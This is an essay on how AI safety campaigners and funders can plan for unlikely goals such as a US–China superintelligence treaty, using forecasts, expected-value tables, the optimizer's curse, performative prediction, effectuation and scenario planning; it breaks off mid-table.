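# How AI safety organizations should plan when success is unlikely by default

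## Planning for an outcome that will probably not happen by itself

Several AI safety organizations have chosen goals that most forecasters expect them to miss. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a coalition of countries to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It began with politicians in the United Kingdom and is now repeating that work in the United States, Canada and Germany. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), urges governments to act at once and not wait for "another warning shot". Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have already drafted a treaty for this purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) combines legal bans on dangerous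 AI research with ways of verifying that countries obey them. The researchers believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they say the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

Events in September 2026 supported them on that last point. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the United States and China to slow down together. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that both presidents rejected the idea, and quoted one analyst as saying that any agreement was "a long way" off. The two presidents set up a dialogue on AI when they met later that month, but analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) still thought substantial cooperation unlikely anytime soon, because both governments see AI as an area of economic and military competition.

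Suppose an organization with ControlAI's goal asks a philanthropic funder for $2 million, and the funder looks up the odds. In *Forecasting AI Futures*, a set of questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 22 forecasters gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would be party by 2030 to any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, and a 25% chance by 2035. Even a treaty much weaker than a ban would count. The funder then finds a likelier goal in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The median member of each group gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The funder asks why the $2 million should not go to a campaign for such a restriction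 instead.

Brandt and Segal surveyed foreign-policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in the spring of 2026 (*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*). More than 80% rated the coherence of AI governance in 2035 below the midpoint of a scale whose top end meant common, enforced rules for all major countries. Anyone working towards such rules, not just treaty campaigners, therefore has to plan for an outcome that most of these experts do not expect.

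Technical researchers can be in the same position. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) reports that its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, so on their view a team trying to make such a system safe in that time will probably fail. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have a narrower goal, which is to understand fully what goes on inside an AI model. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the future he considers most likely, in which researchers never truly solve this problem but their partial results produce good deception detectors that help bring AI systems under control. A planner who counted only the full solution as success would have judged that research worthless.

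### Forecasts, base rates and three urns

Small changes in the event or date being forecast can change the probability a good deal. Metaculus also has a question on whether the United States and China will *sign* a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Forecasters gave this a 26% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035, well above the figures for being party to such a treaty. Part of the gap may come from different people answering the two questions, but part of it makes sense because a government can sign a treaty that its legislature never ratifies.

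Some forecasts give the probability of an outcome on the assumption that somebody takes a particular action, and others assume no such action. Alexander offers one of each kind. He thinks that if the United States decided today that it wanted a pause in AI development and approached China, there would be a 15% chance of the talks ending in a well-designed pause. He gives 40% to the two countries agreeing on such a pause before the "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The second forecast is higher, even though it doesn't assume a willing American government, because it covers many more years, in which an AI disaster could frighten both governments or a different president could take office. An organization planning for a decade should therefore not read too much into a low probability for this year.

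Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in similar past cases. For a treaty on superintelligence, the base rate depends almost entirely on which cases count as similar, and there is no rule for deciding that. A forecaster who counts arms-control treaties between rival powers will find several successes, but one who counts only treaties in which the leading powers gave up a technology they expected to decide their economic and military rivalry will find very few, perhaps none.

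How useful such a number can be depends on the kind of ignorance behind it. In *Effectuation*, a book on how expert entrepreneurs make decisions, Sarasvathy uses three urns to explain these kinds, building on distinctions that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921.

Suppose somebody has to guess what will be drawn next from an urn. If the urn is known to hold fifty green balls and fifty red ones, the guesser faces risk, because the probabilities are known but the next draw is not. If it holds an unknown number of balls in an unknown number of colors, the guesser faces what Sarasvathy calls plain uncertainty. Repeated draws give a better and better estimate of the contents, which eventually turns the problem into one of risk. If the urn holds random objects of any sort, the guesser faces Knightian uncertainty, because the probabilities are unknown and nobody can learn them by drawing more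 objects.

Government restrictions on AI releases look most like the urn of unknown colors. Governments will make many such decisions, and forecasters can learn from each. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension as a restricted release, because the models had already been released, but it was still evidence about what governments are willing to do.

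The world will get only one or two serious attempts at a superintelligence treaty, so planners can't learn the odds from repeated trials, and an election, an accident or the campaign itself can change those odds beforehand. Still, the outcome may be partly predictable. People know a fair amount about what Washington and Beijing want and how inspectors might check a data center, and someone who knows these things should be able to guess better than someone who doesn't. Sarasvathy holds that prediction "simply does not and cannot work" under Knightian uncertainty. That may be right, but it can be hard to tell whether a situation is of that kind, and she grants that even expert entrepreneurs can misjudge how predictable theirs is.

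### What the grant would be worth

The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $100 with a probability of 10%, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $10. For a project that either succeeds or fails, the same idea gives a basic formula:

**value of a project = (probability of success with it − probability of success without it) × value of success − cost**

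The funder compared 16% with 50%. Both are probabilities that something will happen, but this formula uses the change in probability that $2 million would produce, which neither figure shows. If governments are going to restrict AI releases anyway, a campaign for restrictions achieves little, even though its goal is likely to be met.

The funder does have a point, though, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that $2 million would raise the odds of either outcome by one percent, where "odds" means the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. This would add about 0.25 percentage points to the chance of an outcome that starts at 50%, but only about 0.05 points for one that starts at 5%, a plausible figure for a real ban. The treaty would therefore have to be worth more than five times as much as the release restriction to be the better use of the money. Many people who fear extinction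 from superintelligence would say that it is worth far more than that.

Suppose a release restriction is worth $1 billion and the treaty $10 billion. These sums, like the rest of the example, are invented only to show how the formula works.

| Project, at a cost of $2 million | Chance without the grant | Increase from the grant | Value of success | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release restriction | 50% | 0.25 points | $1 billion | about $0.5 million |
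| Treaty, odds rise by one percent | 5% | 0.05 points | $10 billion | about $3 million |
| Treaty, grant has a weaker effect | 5% | 0.01 points | $10 billion | about −$1 million |

The treaty goes from the best use of the money to a waste of it if the assumed effect of the grant shrinks by 0.04 percentage points. None of the forecasts above is nearly that precise, and none is a forecast of a grant's effect. The main difficulty with using the formula for long shots is that, although the formula is correct, the answer depends mostly on the quantity the planner knows least about.

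The difference between the two probabilities can also be negative. Alexander supports activism for a pause, but he worries that its strongest forms could set people against each other or force through a badly designed pause that leaves the world worse off.

Organizations need to estimate the value of success with the same care. Alexander puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 20% and the chance of a pause at 40%. He doesn't lower the 20% to 12%, as he would if every pause removed the whole danger, because he argues that pauses are likelier in worlds that were already safer and that they mostly postpone the danger. He also supposes, using numbers he calls fake, that humanity would have about a 15% chance of destroying itself in some other way during a thirty-year pause. He still thinks a pause is probably worth having, but by his reasoning, a campaign that multiplies its small probability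 of success by the value of saving everyone alive greatly overstates what success would achieve.

### Three ways to plan

In expected-value planning, a funder estimates each project's expected value per unit of cost and funds the highest, much as a company compares investments by net present value. The best reason to plan this way is that money spent on a treaty can't be spent on interpretability or anything else, and a common measure lets the funder compare them. This method can also justify a long shot that a funder who backed only likely outcomes would turn down.

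Effectuation is Sarasvathy's name for planning that starts from available means and partners' commitments, and relies as little as possible on prediction. The planner limits each commitment to an "affordable loss", an amount they can bear to lose, regardless of the expected return. In Sarasvathy's example, someone who carries an umbrella does not need to know whether it will rain. The strongest argument for effectuation is that people can use it to decide what to do even when nobody can give a useful probability, and that new partners can make previously unreachable outcomes possible. The umbrella example may not apply well to a treaty, because a campaign group cannot easily obtain the consent of the US and Chinese governments.

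Real-options reasoning divides a project into stages. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to expand, delay, change or abandon a project after learning more, and the planner pays a little now to hold it. A big advantage of this approach is that a funder who has not spent everything can use news that arrives while the project is running. In late September 2026, for instance, a funder could read in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the new dialogue would meet by November. The funder could have paid for a few months of work and decided on the rest of the $2 million after that meeting.

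So the same application could get three different answers. An expected-value planner would estimate the effect of the $2 million and pay all of it or none. A funder who thinks effectually would ask how much they could lose without regret, and which legislators, experts and donors had already committed themselves. An options planner would offer perhaps a tenth of the money and set a date for the next decision. The methods overlap. The options planner, for instance, still has to do some forecasting, because the value of waiting depends on how likely new information is to change the decision.

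The outcome of a single campaign cannot show when one way of planning leads to better decisions than another. A grant to a project with a 5% chance of success will usually fail even if it was the right grant to make, and a treaty will sometimes follow a foolish grant. A fair comparison should be based on what the planner could have known at the time, including whether anyone could estimate the difference the money would make, and whether the planner could stop halfway with most of the money left or would lose the years in which a treaty was still possible. It also matters whether the people who would bear the loss had agreed to risk it.

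## Deciding how much weight to give a forecast

A funder who ranks projects by forecast can make at least four mistakes. They can confuse the probability of an outcome with a project's effect on it, overlook that the forecast may change the outcome, choose the project whose value they most overestimated, or trust a number when nobody agrees which past cases are comparable. Better expected-value reasoning fully corrects only the first mistake.

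### Probability and effect

Suppose two campaigns cost the same and aim at equally valuable outcomes. The first would raise the chance of its outcome from 2% to 3%, and the second would raise the chance of its outcome from 60% to 60.2%. The first does five times as much good in expectation, because it adds one percentage point rather than 0.2, but a funder who prefers likely outcomes will pay for the second.

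The formula for a project's value already avoids this mistake, but the funder still has to decide whether to believe the numbers, and the claim about the unlikely outcome is much bolder. Going from 2% to 3% raises the odds of success by about half, while going from 60% to 60.2% raises them by less than 1%. A campaign that promises the full percentage point is claiming that it will provide a third of the final 3% chance, and it should be able to explain how.

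The same confusion can make a danger look too small. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gave the example of a large asteroid heading for Earth. People would probably try to divert it and might well succeed, so a forecast that allowed for their efforts would give a low chance of extinction. But if people did nothing because the forecast was low, the danger would return. The reader added that AI is a harder case because companies make their systems more controllable anyway, as part of building a good product, so nobody can say what "no effort" would look like. A planner estimating the chance of success "without the project" therefore has to specify what everyone else would be doing.

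The funder needs two conditional forecasts, one assuming the grant is made and one assuming it isn't. These are hard to find. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute writes in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that conditional policy forecasts, such as how much various safeguards would reduce cyber risk from AI, are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers, but that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, have no good way to collect them. Even a well-made conditional forecast can mislead if the condition is also a sign of something else. For example, a treaty may be more likely in a year when donors double ControlAI's budget partly because donors give more when a treaty already looks close. The two forecasts should therefore assume the same circumstances up to the grant decision.

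No one can check such an estimate against results, either. In the invented example of the $2 million grant, the money raised the chance of a treaty from 5% to 5.05%. To detect that difference with the usual 95% confidence, a researcher would have to watch about 1.5 million campaigns with the grant and as many without it. An applicant can only argue for the effect step by step, for example by saying which officials the money would help them reach and why those officials matter.

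### Forecasts that change the outcome

Imagine a campaign that five organizations could join. Joining costs each of them 1, and success is worth 10 to each, whether or not it joined. The chance of success is 50% if all five join and 1% otherwise. The expected value to any one organization depends on what the other four do:

| | The other four all join | At least one of the four stays out |
|---|---|---|
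| Join | 50% × 10 − 1 = 4 | 1% × 10 − 1 = −0.9 |
| Stay out | 1% × 10 = 0.1 | 1% × 10 = 0.1 |

An organization should join if it thinks there is more than about a 20% chance that all the others will. This is a higher bar than it sounds, because if the other four decide independently, each has to be about 67% likely to join.

Suppose a respected forecaster gives the campaign a 1% chance. Each organization infers that some of the others will stay out, so it stays out too, and the chance is then 1%. If the forecaster had announced 50%, each would have inferred that the others were joining and joined too, and the chance would have been 50%. Either forecast would count as accurate in the forecaster's track record, but the five organizations together gain an expected 20 if they all join and only 0.5 if they all stay out.

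Economists have worried about this for nearly a century. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change what people do and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani (on prices) and Simon (on elections) replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that matches the outcome it causes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) strengthens their result by showing that forecasters can always find such predictions efficiently and make them pass strict tests of calibration (roughly, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time). The paper adds that these predictions are "not always desirable", and the 1% forecast for the five organizations is an example.

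Often the effect will be milder. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a forecast that pulls the true probability part of the way towards itself:

**new probability = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original probability**

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the forecast's influence. If a treaty has a 20% chance, a forecaster announces 4%, and α is 0.5, the chance drops to 12%. The treaty will then probably fail, and people may credit the forecaster with predicting it. But as long as α is below 1, only the original 20% is exactly right in this model, so an accurate forecaster does no harm. In the five-organization game, 1% and 50% are both accurate, so an accurate forecaster can still do harm.

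A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. The same paper gives the example of an election in which a near-certain prediction of victory keeps the winner's supporters at home and makes the result closer. Campaigners who exaggerate their cause's chances to help it may hurt it in the same way, and they risk losing credibility if someone checks.

Expected-value reasoning solves part of the problem. If the forecaster publishes two conditional forecasts, 50% if all five join and 1% otherwise, everyone can see what joint action would be worth. But an organization that doubts the other four will join is still right, given that doubt, to stay out. A pledge that takes effect only once all five have signed would remove this difficulty, because an organization that signed would lose nothing if another refused and would gain 4 instead of 0.1 if all the others signed.

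How much this matters depends on whether the people who decide the outcome are watching each other. A government that restrains only its own AI companies takes on the disadvantages without removing the danger, so a coalition of countries resembles the game in this respect. A forecast by 22 people on Metaculus seems unlikely to sway either president, but it could easily put off a funder whose money the campaign needs. In interpretability research, a forecast may affect who pays for a deception detector, but it can't affect whether the detector works.

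### The optimizer's curse

A funder who ranks projects by estimated effect should expect the top one to achieve less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. Every estimate contains some error, and the project ranked first tends to be one whose effect was overestimated. The decision analysts Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose ten projects are each worth $1 million. The estimate for each is right on average but has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation, or typical size, of $1 million. The highest of the ten estimates will be too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, according to a calculation by Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). On average, the project with the highest estimate will therefore appear to be worth about $2.5 million. With only three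 projects, the average excess is 0.85 standard deviations.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when projects differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to rank first on merit. But it weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their correction (2007) raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. Errors that all the estimates share do less damage to the ranking. If every applicant to an AI safety fund is too optimistic about how much time is left, the best application may still rank first, although all of the projects will fall short of their forecasts.

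Estimates of long shots tend to have bigger errors because people know less about them. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 projects, half "grounded" and half "speculative". The two kinds were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. An evaluator who picked the project with the highest estimate chose a speculative one 93% of the time, and that was usually the wrong choice. An evaluator who ignored the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives.

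Smith and Winkler's remedy is to mix each estimate with a prior, which is a guess made before the evaluation. The weight on the estimate is

**weight = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)**

and the rest of the weight goes to the prior. In titotal's simulation the true values had a spread of 100 lives. The grounded estimates, with errors of 50, got a weight of 0.8, and the speculative ones, with errors of 200, got 0.2. With these weights the evaluator chose correctly between the best grounded and best speculative project about 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

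In the grant example, the weights can change which campaign ranks first. The estimated value was about $3 million for the treaty campaign and about $0.5 million for the campaign for a release restriction. With a prior of zero and titotal's weights, these values fall to $0.6 million and $0.4 million, so the treaty campaign still ranks first. But if the errors in the treaty estimate are three times the spread of true values instead of twice, the estimate's weight is 0.1 and the treaty campaign's value falls to $0.3 million, which is less than the restriction campaign's.

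Someone who favors long shots can fairly object that their true values, as well as the forecast errors, are more spread out. A few treaty campaigns might be worth a hundred times as much as the typical one, whereas ordinary policy campaigns probably differ less. The formula accounts for this because it uses the ratio of the two spreads, so the weight stays the same if both double.

In principle, expected-value reasoning can correct for the optimizer's curse, because a funder who starts with the right prior and updates it correctly should expect no disappointment on average. Ben-Haim asks where that prior would come from, and proposes instead that the planner set a minimum acceptable result and choose the option that would still reach it under the largest errors. GiveWell, a charity evaluator with far better data than any treaty campaign has, makes no general correction for the curse. However,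 titotal notes that it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. For AI safety grants, a rough discount on the most speculative estimates is probably better than none, though the discounted estimates would still not be measurements.

### Which past cases count

A reference class is the set of past cases from which forecasters take a base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no reference class exists for human extinction caused by AI, and that governments should therefore not base policy on its probability. They compare it with events that are easier to forecast. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones, and accident data are good enough for car insurers. Political events such as a country leaving the eurozone are harder, because an analyst could class them as failed negotiations, withdrawals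 from international agreements or forced currency changes. They consider extinction from AI much harder still. People have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster without past cases can sometimes use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects the two. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond, so forecasts depend on personal judgment, which varies widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the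 median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Track records can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a number below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better. Forecasts about distant dates are even harder to judge, because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to use the score. The tournament's organizers tried to get around this by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method worked for forecasting the effects of Covid policies, but they suspect it will encourage people to copy published medians where there is little evidence.

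One reply is that people who do without numbers still rely on a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but another reader pointed out that nobody can be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk. Scott Alexander had already answered a similar argument from the economist Tyler Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. One could argue for a base rate of 0%, because about a hundred major inventions have not killed humanity, or of about 100%, because every more intelligent human species wiped out its predecessor. Alexander concludes that a base rate needs as much justification as any other estimate, and that total uncertainty is no reason to expect safety.

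Defenders of forecasting also point to political events that seemed unprecedented. In mid-December 2021, when commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. They had raised it to 70% by February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. This is good evidence that forecasts can help with a near-term political question, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute. They object only to using extinction forecasts in public policy, and they allow that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, which would include a philanthropic funder.

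A superintelligence treaty is harder to forecast than the invasion but easier than extinction, so a forecast of one has some value but shouldn't be treated as accurate to the nearest percentage point.

Forecasters have a poor record on AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that forecasting experts deserve more trust than AI experts, at least for AI milestones, which they thought were more feasible to forecast than extinction. A planner should probably move a superforecaster's date for an AI milestone earlier, though superforecasters may be better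 at forecasting treaties.

An organization can use expected value to check whether a disagreement about reference classes affects its decision, though not to settle which class is right. Suppose the $2 million grant raises the chance of a treaty by one percent of its current value, and the treaty is worth $10 billion. The grant's expected benefit then exceeds its cost if the treaty's chance without it is above about 2%, and the grant beats the release restriction if that chance is above about 2.6%. Two forecasters who estimate 5% and 15% would both make the grant, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement. If one of them estimated 1% instead, the decision would depend on which reference class they chose.

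### Is forecasting worth paying for?

In 2026 Abramov, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year, argued that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, should stop funding forecasting. By Abramov's count they had spent nearly $100 million on it, with little to show for it. Work on other causes had got hens out of cages and saved lives from malaria, but Abramov knew of hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision on something that mattered. Abramov added that funders who justify risky grants by the occasional huge success have to stop when the success doesn't come. Abramov suspected that forecasting persisted because it was fun and part of the community's culture.

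The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive agreed with many of these concerns and said that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream", but also said that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and that senior US national security officials had taken an interest in its finding that AI might soon match the best human forecasters. Most of the details are confidential. In the clearest public example, two findings from the 2022 tournament partly inspired Coefficient Giving, a large funder, to invite proposals for better benchmarks. Forecasters expected AI systems to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks turned out to have little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects.

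That example shows that a forecast changed a decision, but not that it improved the decision. The confidential examples may be stronger, but outsiders can't judge them, and the person describing them runs an organization that depends on this funding. Abramov asked the institute to estimate how valuable each changed decision was and how much more likely its work had made the change. A treaty campaign faces the same calculation, and it is about as hard there. The institute would rather have funders compare it with think tanks and data publishers, whose benefits are also diffuse, but Abramov didn't think this was a reason to prefer the institute to those organizations.

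An AI safety organization can read a public forecast without first settling this dispute, since reading one takes an hour or two. But before commissioning one, it should name the decision that the forecast could change, and then ask for a conditional forecast that bears on that decision.

### Deadlines that move

Forecasts can be more useful for deciding when to do something than for deciding what to do. The AI Futures Project, a research group, regularly updates its forecasts of when AI will reach certain levels of ability. These forecasts give campaigners a rough deadline, and the updates show how quickly it can change.

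In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

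Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected this system to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

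They checked the new forecast with several methods, whose central dates ran from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement adds only limited support, because an error in METR's report, the biggest influence on the forecast, would shift several of the dates together. The researchers also couldn't confidently explain why their earlier model had been wrong. Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, but also that many people remained skeptical.

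The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it gives a treaty campaign a deadline rather than evidence that the campaign can't succeed. It also affects how to interpret other forecasts. For example, Metaculus's 16% chance of a US–China treaty by 2030 includes treaties that would take effect in 2028 or 2029, which may be too late if Lifland and colleagues are right.

It would still be rash to rebuild a plan around 2027, because a forecast that moved by more than a year in three months could move again, in either direction. A campaign should ask which parts of its work would be wasted if the deadline came a year earlier than expected, and which would be wasted if it came five years later.

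### When a forecast should change the plan

Before acting on a forecast, a planner can ask:

1. Which decision would change, and at what number?
2. Does the forecast cover the right event and date, under the conditions the plan would create?
3. How well have these forecasters done on similar questions, and in which direction have they erred?
4. Would the forecast still be right if everyone involved believed it?

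Metaculus's 16% forecast fails the second question as a guide to the $2 million grant. A forecast for an actual ban would be more relevant, but a drop from 8% to 5% should not change the funder's decision, because both figures are well above 2.6%, the probability at which the decision changes in the invented example.

The AI Futures Project's update is more useful as a guide to timing. If a campaign had planned to spend 2027 on research and approach ministers in 2028, the update is a good reason to approach some of them now. This holds even for a planner who gives it only a one-in-three chance of being right, because the campaign would lose little by meeting ministers early, and waiting might make the meetings useless.

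## Planning backwards from the goal and forwards from present means

Suppose the applicant for the $2 million is a group of twelve people who want a treaty banning superintelligence. Three used to work in government, three are engineers who know how data centers run, two are treaty lawyers and two are China specialists. The other two are a director and a fundraiser. They could start with the treaty and work out what has to happen before governments agree to it, which is a form of what Sarasvathy calls causal planning. Or they could start with the twelve people they have and work out what they can do next month, which is effectuation.

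### Working backwards from the treaty

An organization first has to decide what counts as success. "A treaty" is too loose, because it could mean an agreement that merely monitors AI. In June 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued that people working on AI policy should start from an "endgame", a state of the world in which AI poses a negligible risk to humanity's survival and people are still free to choose their future. An endgame and a strategy for reaching it form a "theory of victory". The strategy has to be plausible and tell people what to do. This rules out persuading every AI company to voluntarily stop at once, which is implausible, and hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier, which gives people nothing to do.

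A small but steady risk would not meet this standard. In an earlier post, Convergence Analysis pointed out that a 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century. A treaty that left that much risk would only gain time, which may be worth having, but the group should know whether that is its goal. Suppose it decides that, by the end of 2029, every country able to build superintelligence should have banned it, and inspectors should be able to detect a violation early enough to stop it.

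Next, the group lists what must be true for this to happen:

1. The US government wants a ban.
2. The Chinese government wants a ban.
3. Inspectors can check compliance without learning secrets that either side would refuse to share.
4. The ban takes effect before anyone builds superintelligence.
5. Other countries with enough computer chips join, or the members can stop them.

If the five conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of being met, the chance of success is 0.5^5, or about 3.1%. The 50% is only illustrative, and is probably too high for the two governments. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against relying on the two leaders, but also against ruling them out.

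Raising one condition from 50% to 80% lifts the overall probability to 5%. An extra ten percentage points helps most when added to the least likely condition. Going from 20% to 30% raises the overall probability by half, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by an eighth. The overall probability also can't exceed that of the least likely condition. If there is a 5% chance that Beijing will want a ban, the treaty has at most a 5% chance, even if everything else is certain.

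But the weakest condition is the best place to work only if the group can improve it. Twelve people may be unable to raise the chance of Chinese agreement by even one percentage point. Since three of them are engineers, they might add ten points to the chance of workable inspections, which would raise the total from 3.1% to about 3.8%.

Planners can easily overlook a condition that their goal depends on. Convergence Analysis describes how the physicist Niels Bohr tried to prevent a nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Bohr gained President Roosevelt's interest, but then had a disastrous meeting with Winston Churchill, and Roosevelt deferred to Churchill. A plan that listed Roosevelt's agreement but not Churchill's would have looked half finished when it was about to fail.

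The last step is to look for other routes. A second independent route with the same 3.1% chance would raise the total to about 6.2%. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require trust. The two governments might agree now on what would make them stop, and delay the ban until those signs appeared. This route is not fully independent, because it also needs both governments and some way of checking compliance. If it shares the first three conditions with the original plan and has its own versions of the other two, the total is 5.5%, still much better than 3.1%.

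### The trouble with multiplying

The 3.1% is probably wrong even if every 50% is right. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who thinks a catastrophe from AI very likely, used this case in *The multiple stage fallacy* to argue that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

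His main point is that each probability should assume that all the earlier stages have gone well. People find this hard because they keep picturing the world in which they expected failure. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, and they forget that some stages may be unnecessary. Silver's sixth stage, for example, was a fight at the party convention. LessWrong's entry on the *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that this fight never happened because Trump had already won enough delegates.

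*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, from the complex systems institute NECSI, criticizes Silver for treating the stages as independent and notes that the other candidates faced difficulties too. If each of the 17 major candidates had had a 50% chance of passing each of six independent stages, their chances of nomination would have added up to only 27%, although one of them was almost certain to be nominated.

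The treaty's conditions probably depend on one another in the same way. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an AI accident that frightens governments. If it happens, each of the five conditions has an 80% chance of being met, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five is 16.4%, more than five times the earlier figure. Meeting one condition could also make another less likely. If Washington became very eager for a ban, Beijing might suspect a trick to preserve the American lead, and then multiplying the separate chances would give too high a figure.

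Yudkowsky recommends never using this kind of reasoning. His most extreme example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier stages, that he knew of only one likely route to success, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another reader thought Kaufman had probably still not adjusted his later probabilities enough. If cryonics companies beat long odds and kept their patients frozen, it would likely be because cryonics had become big and successful, which would also improve the odds of the later stages.

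Silver's forecast is only one case, and a low probability may have been reasonable in 2015. Yudkowsky's advice seems too strong for the policy group, because a list of conditions helps it find neglected work even if nobody believes the product of the probabilities. But the group shouldn't give its funder the 3.1% as a forecast.

### Testing the plan against several futures

Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning, which means testing a strategy against several plausible futures. The planner picks a few important uncertainties and combines their possible values. For example, the economist Anton Korinek considered three futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. AGI arrives in about five years, in about twenty, or not in any period that matters for planning. Anthropic has considered three levels of difficulty in making AI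 safe. Combining these gives nine scenarios, which is useful because the best outcome on one question can depend on the answer to the other. Someone who generally wants AGI to arrive late might want it sooner if making it safe turned out to be easy.

The number of combinations grows very fast. One study of EU competition law had 486, so its authors examined each feature separately and lost the effects of combining them. Another had more than 15 million. Its authors used a survey of experts and a computer method to reduce these to four, but as Convergence Analysis says, the four are only as predictive as the experts' forecasts. A group of twelve should probably stick to two features:

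| | An AI accident alarms governments | No such accident happens |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible by 2028 | Governments want a text within weeks | A treaty is probably out of reach, and emergency limits at home are the best hope |
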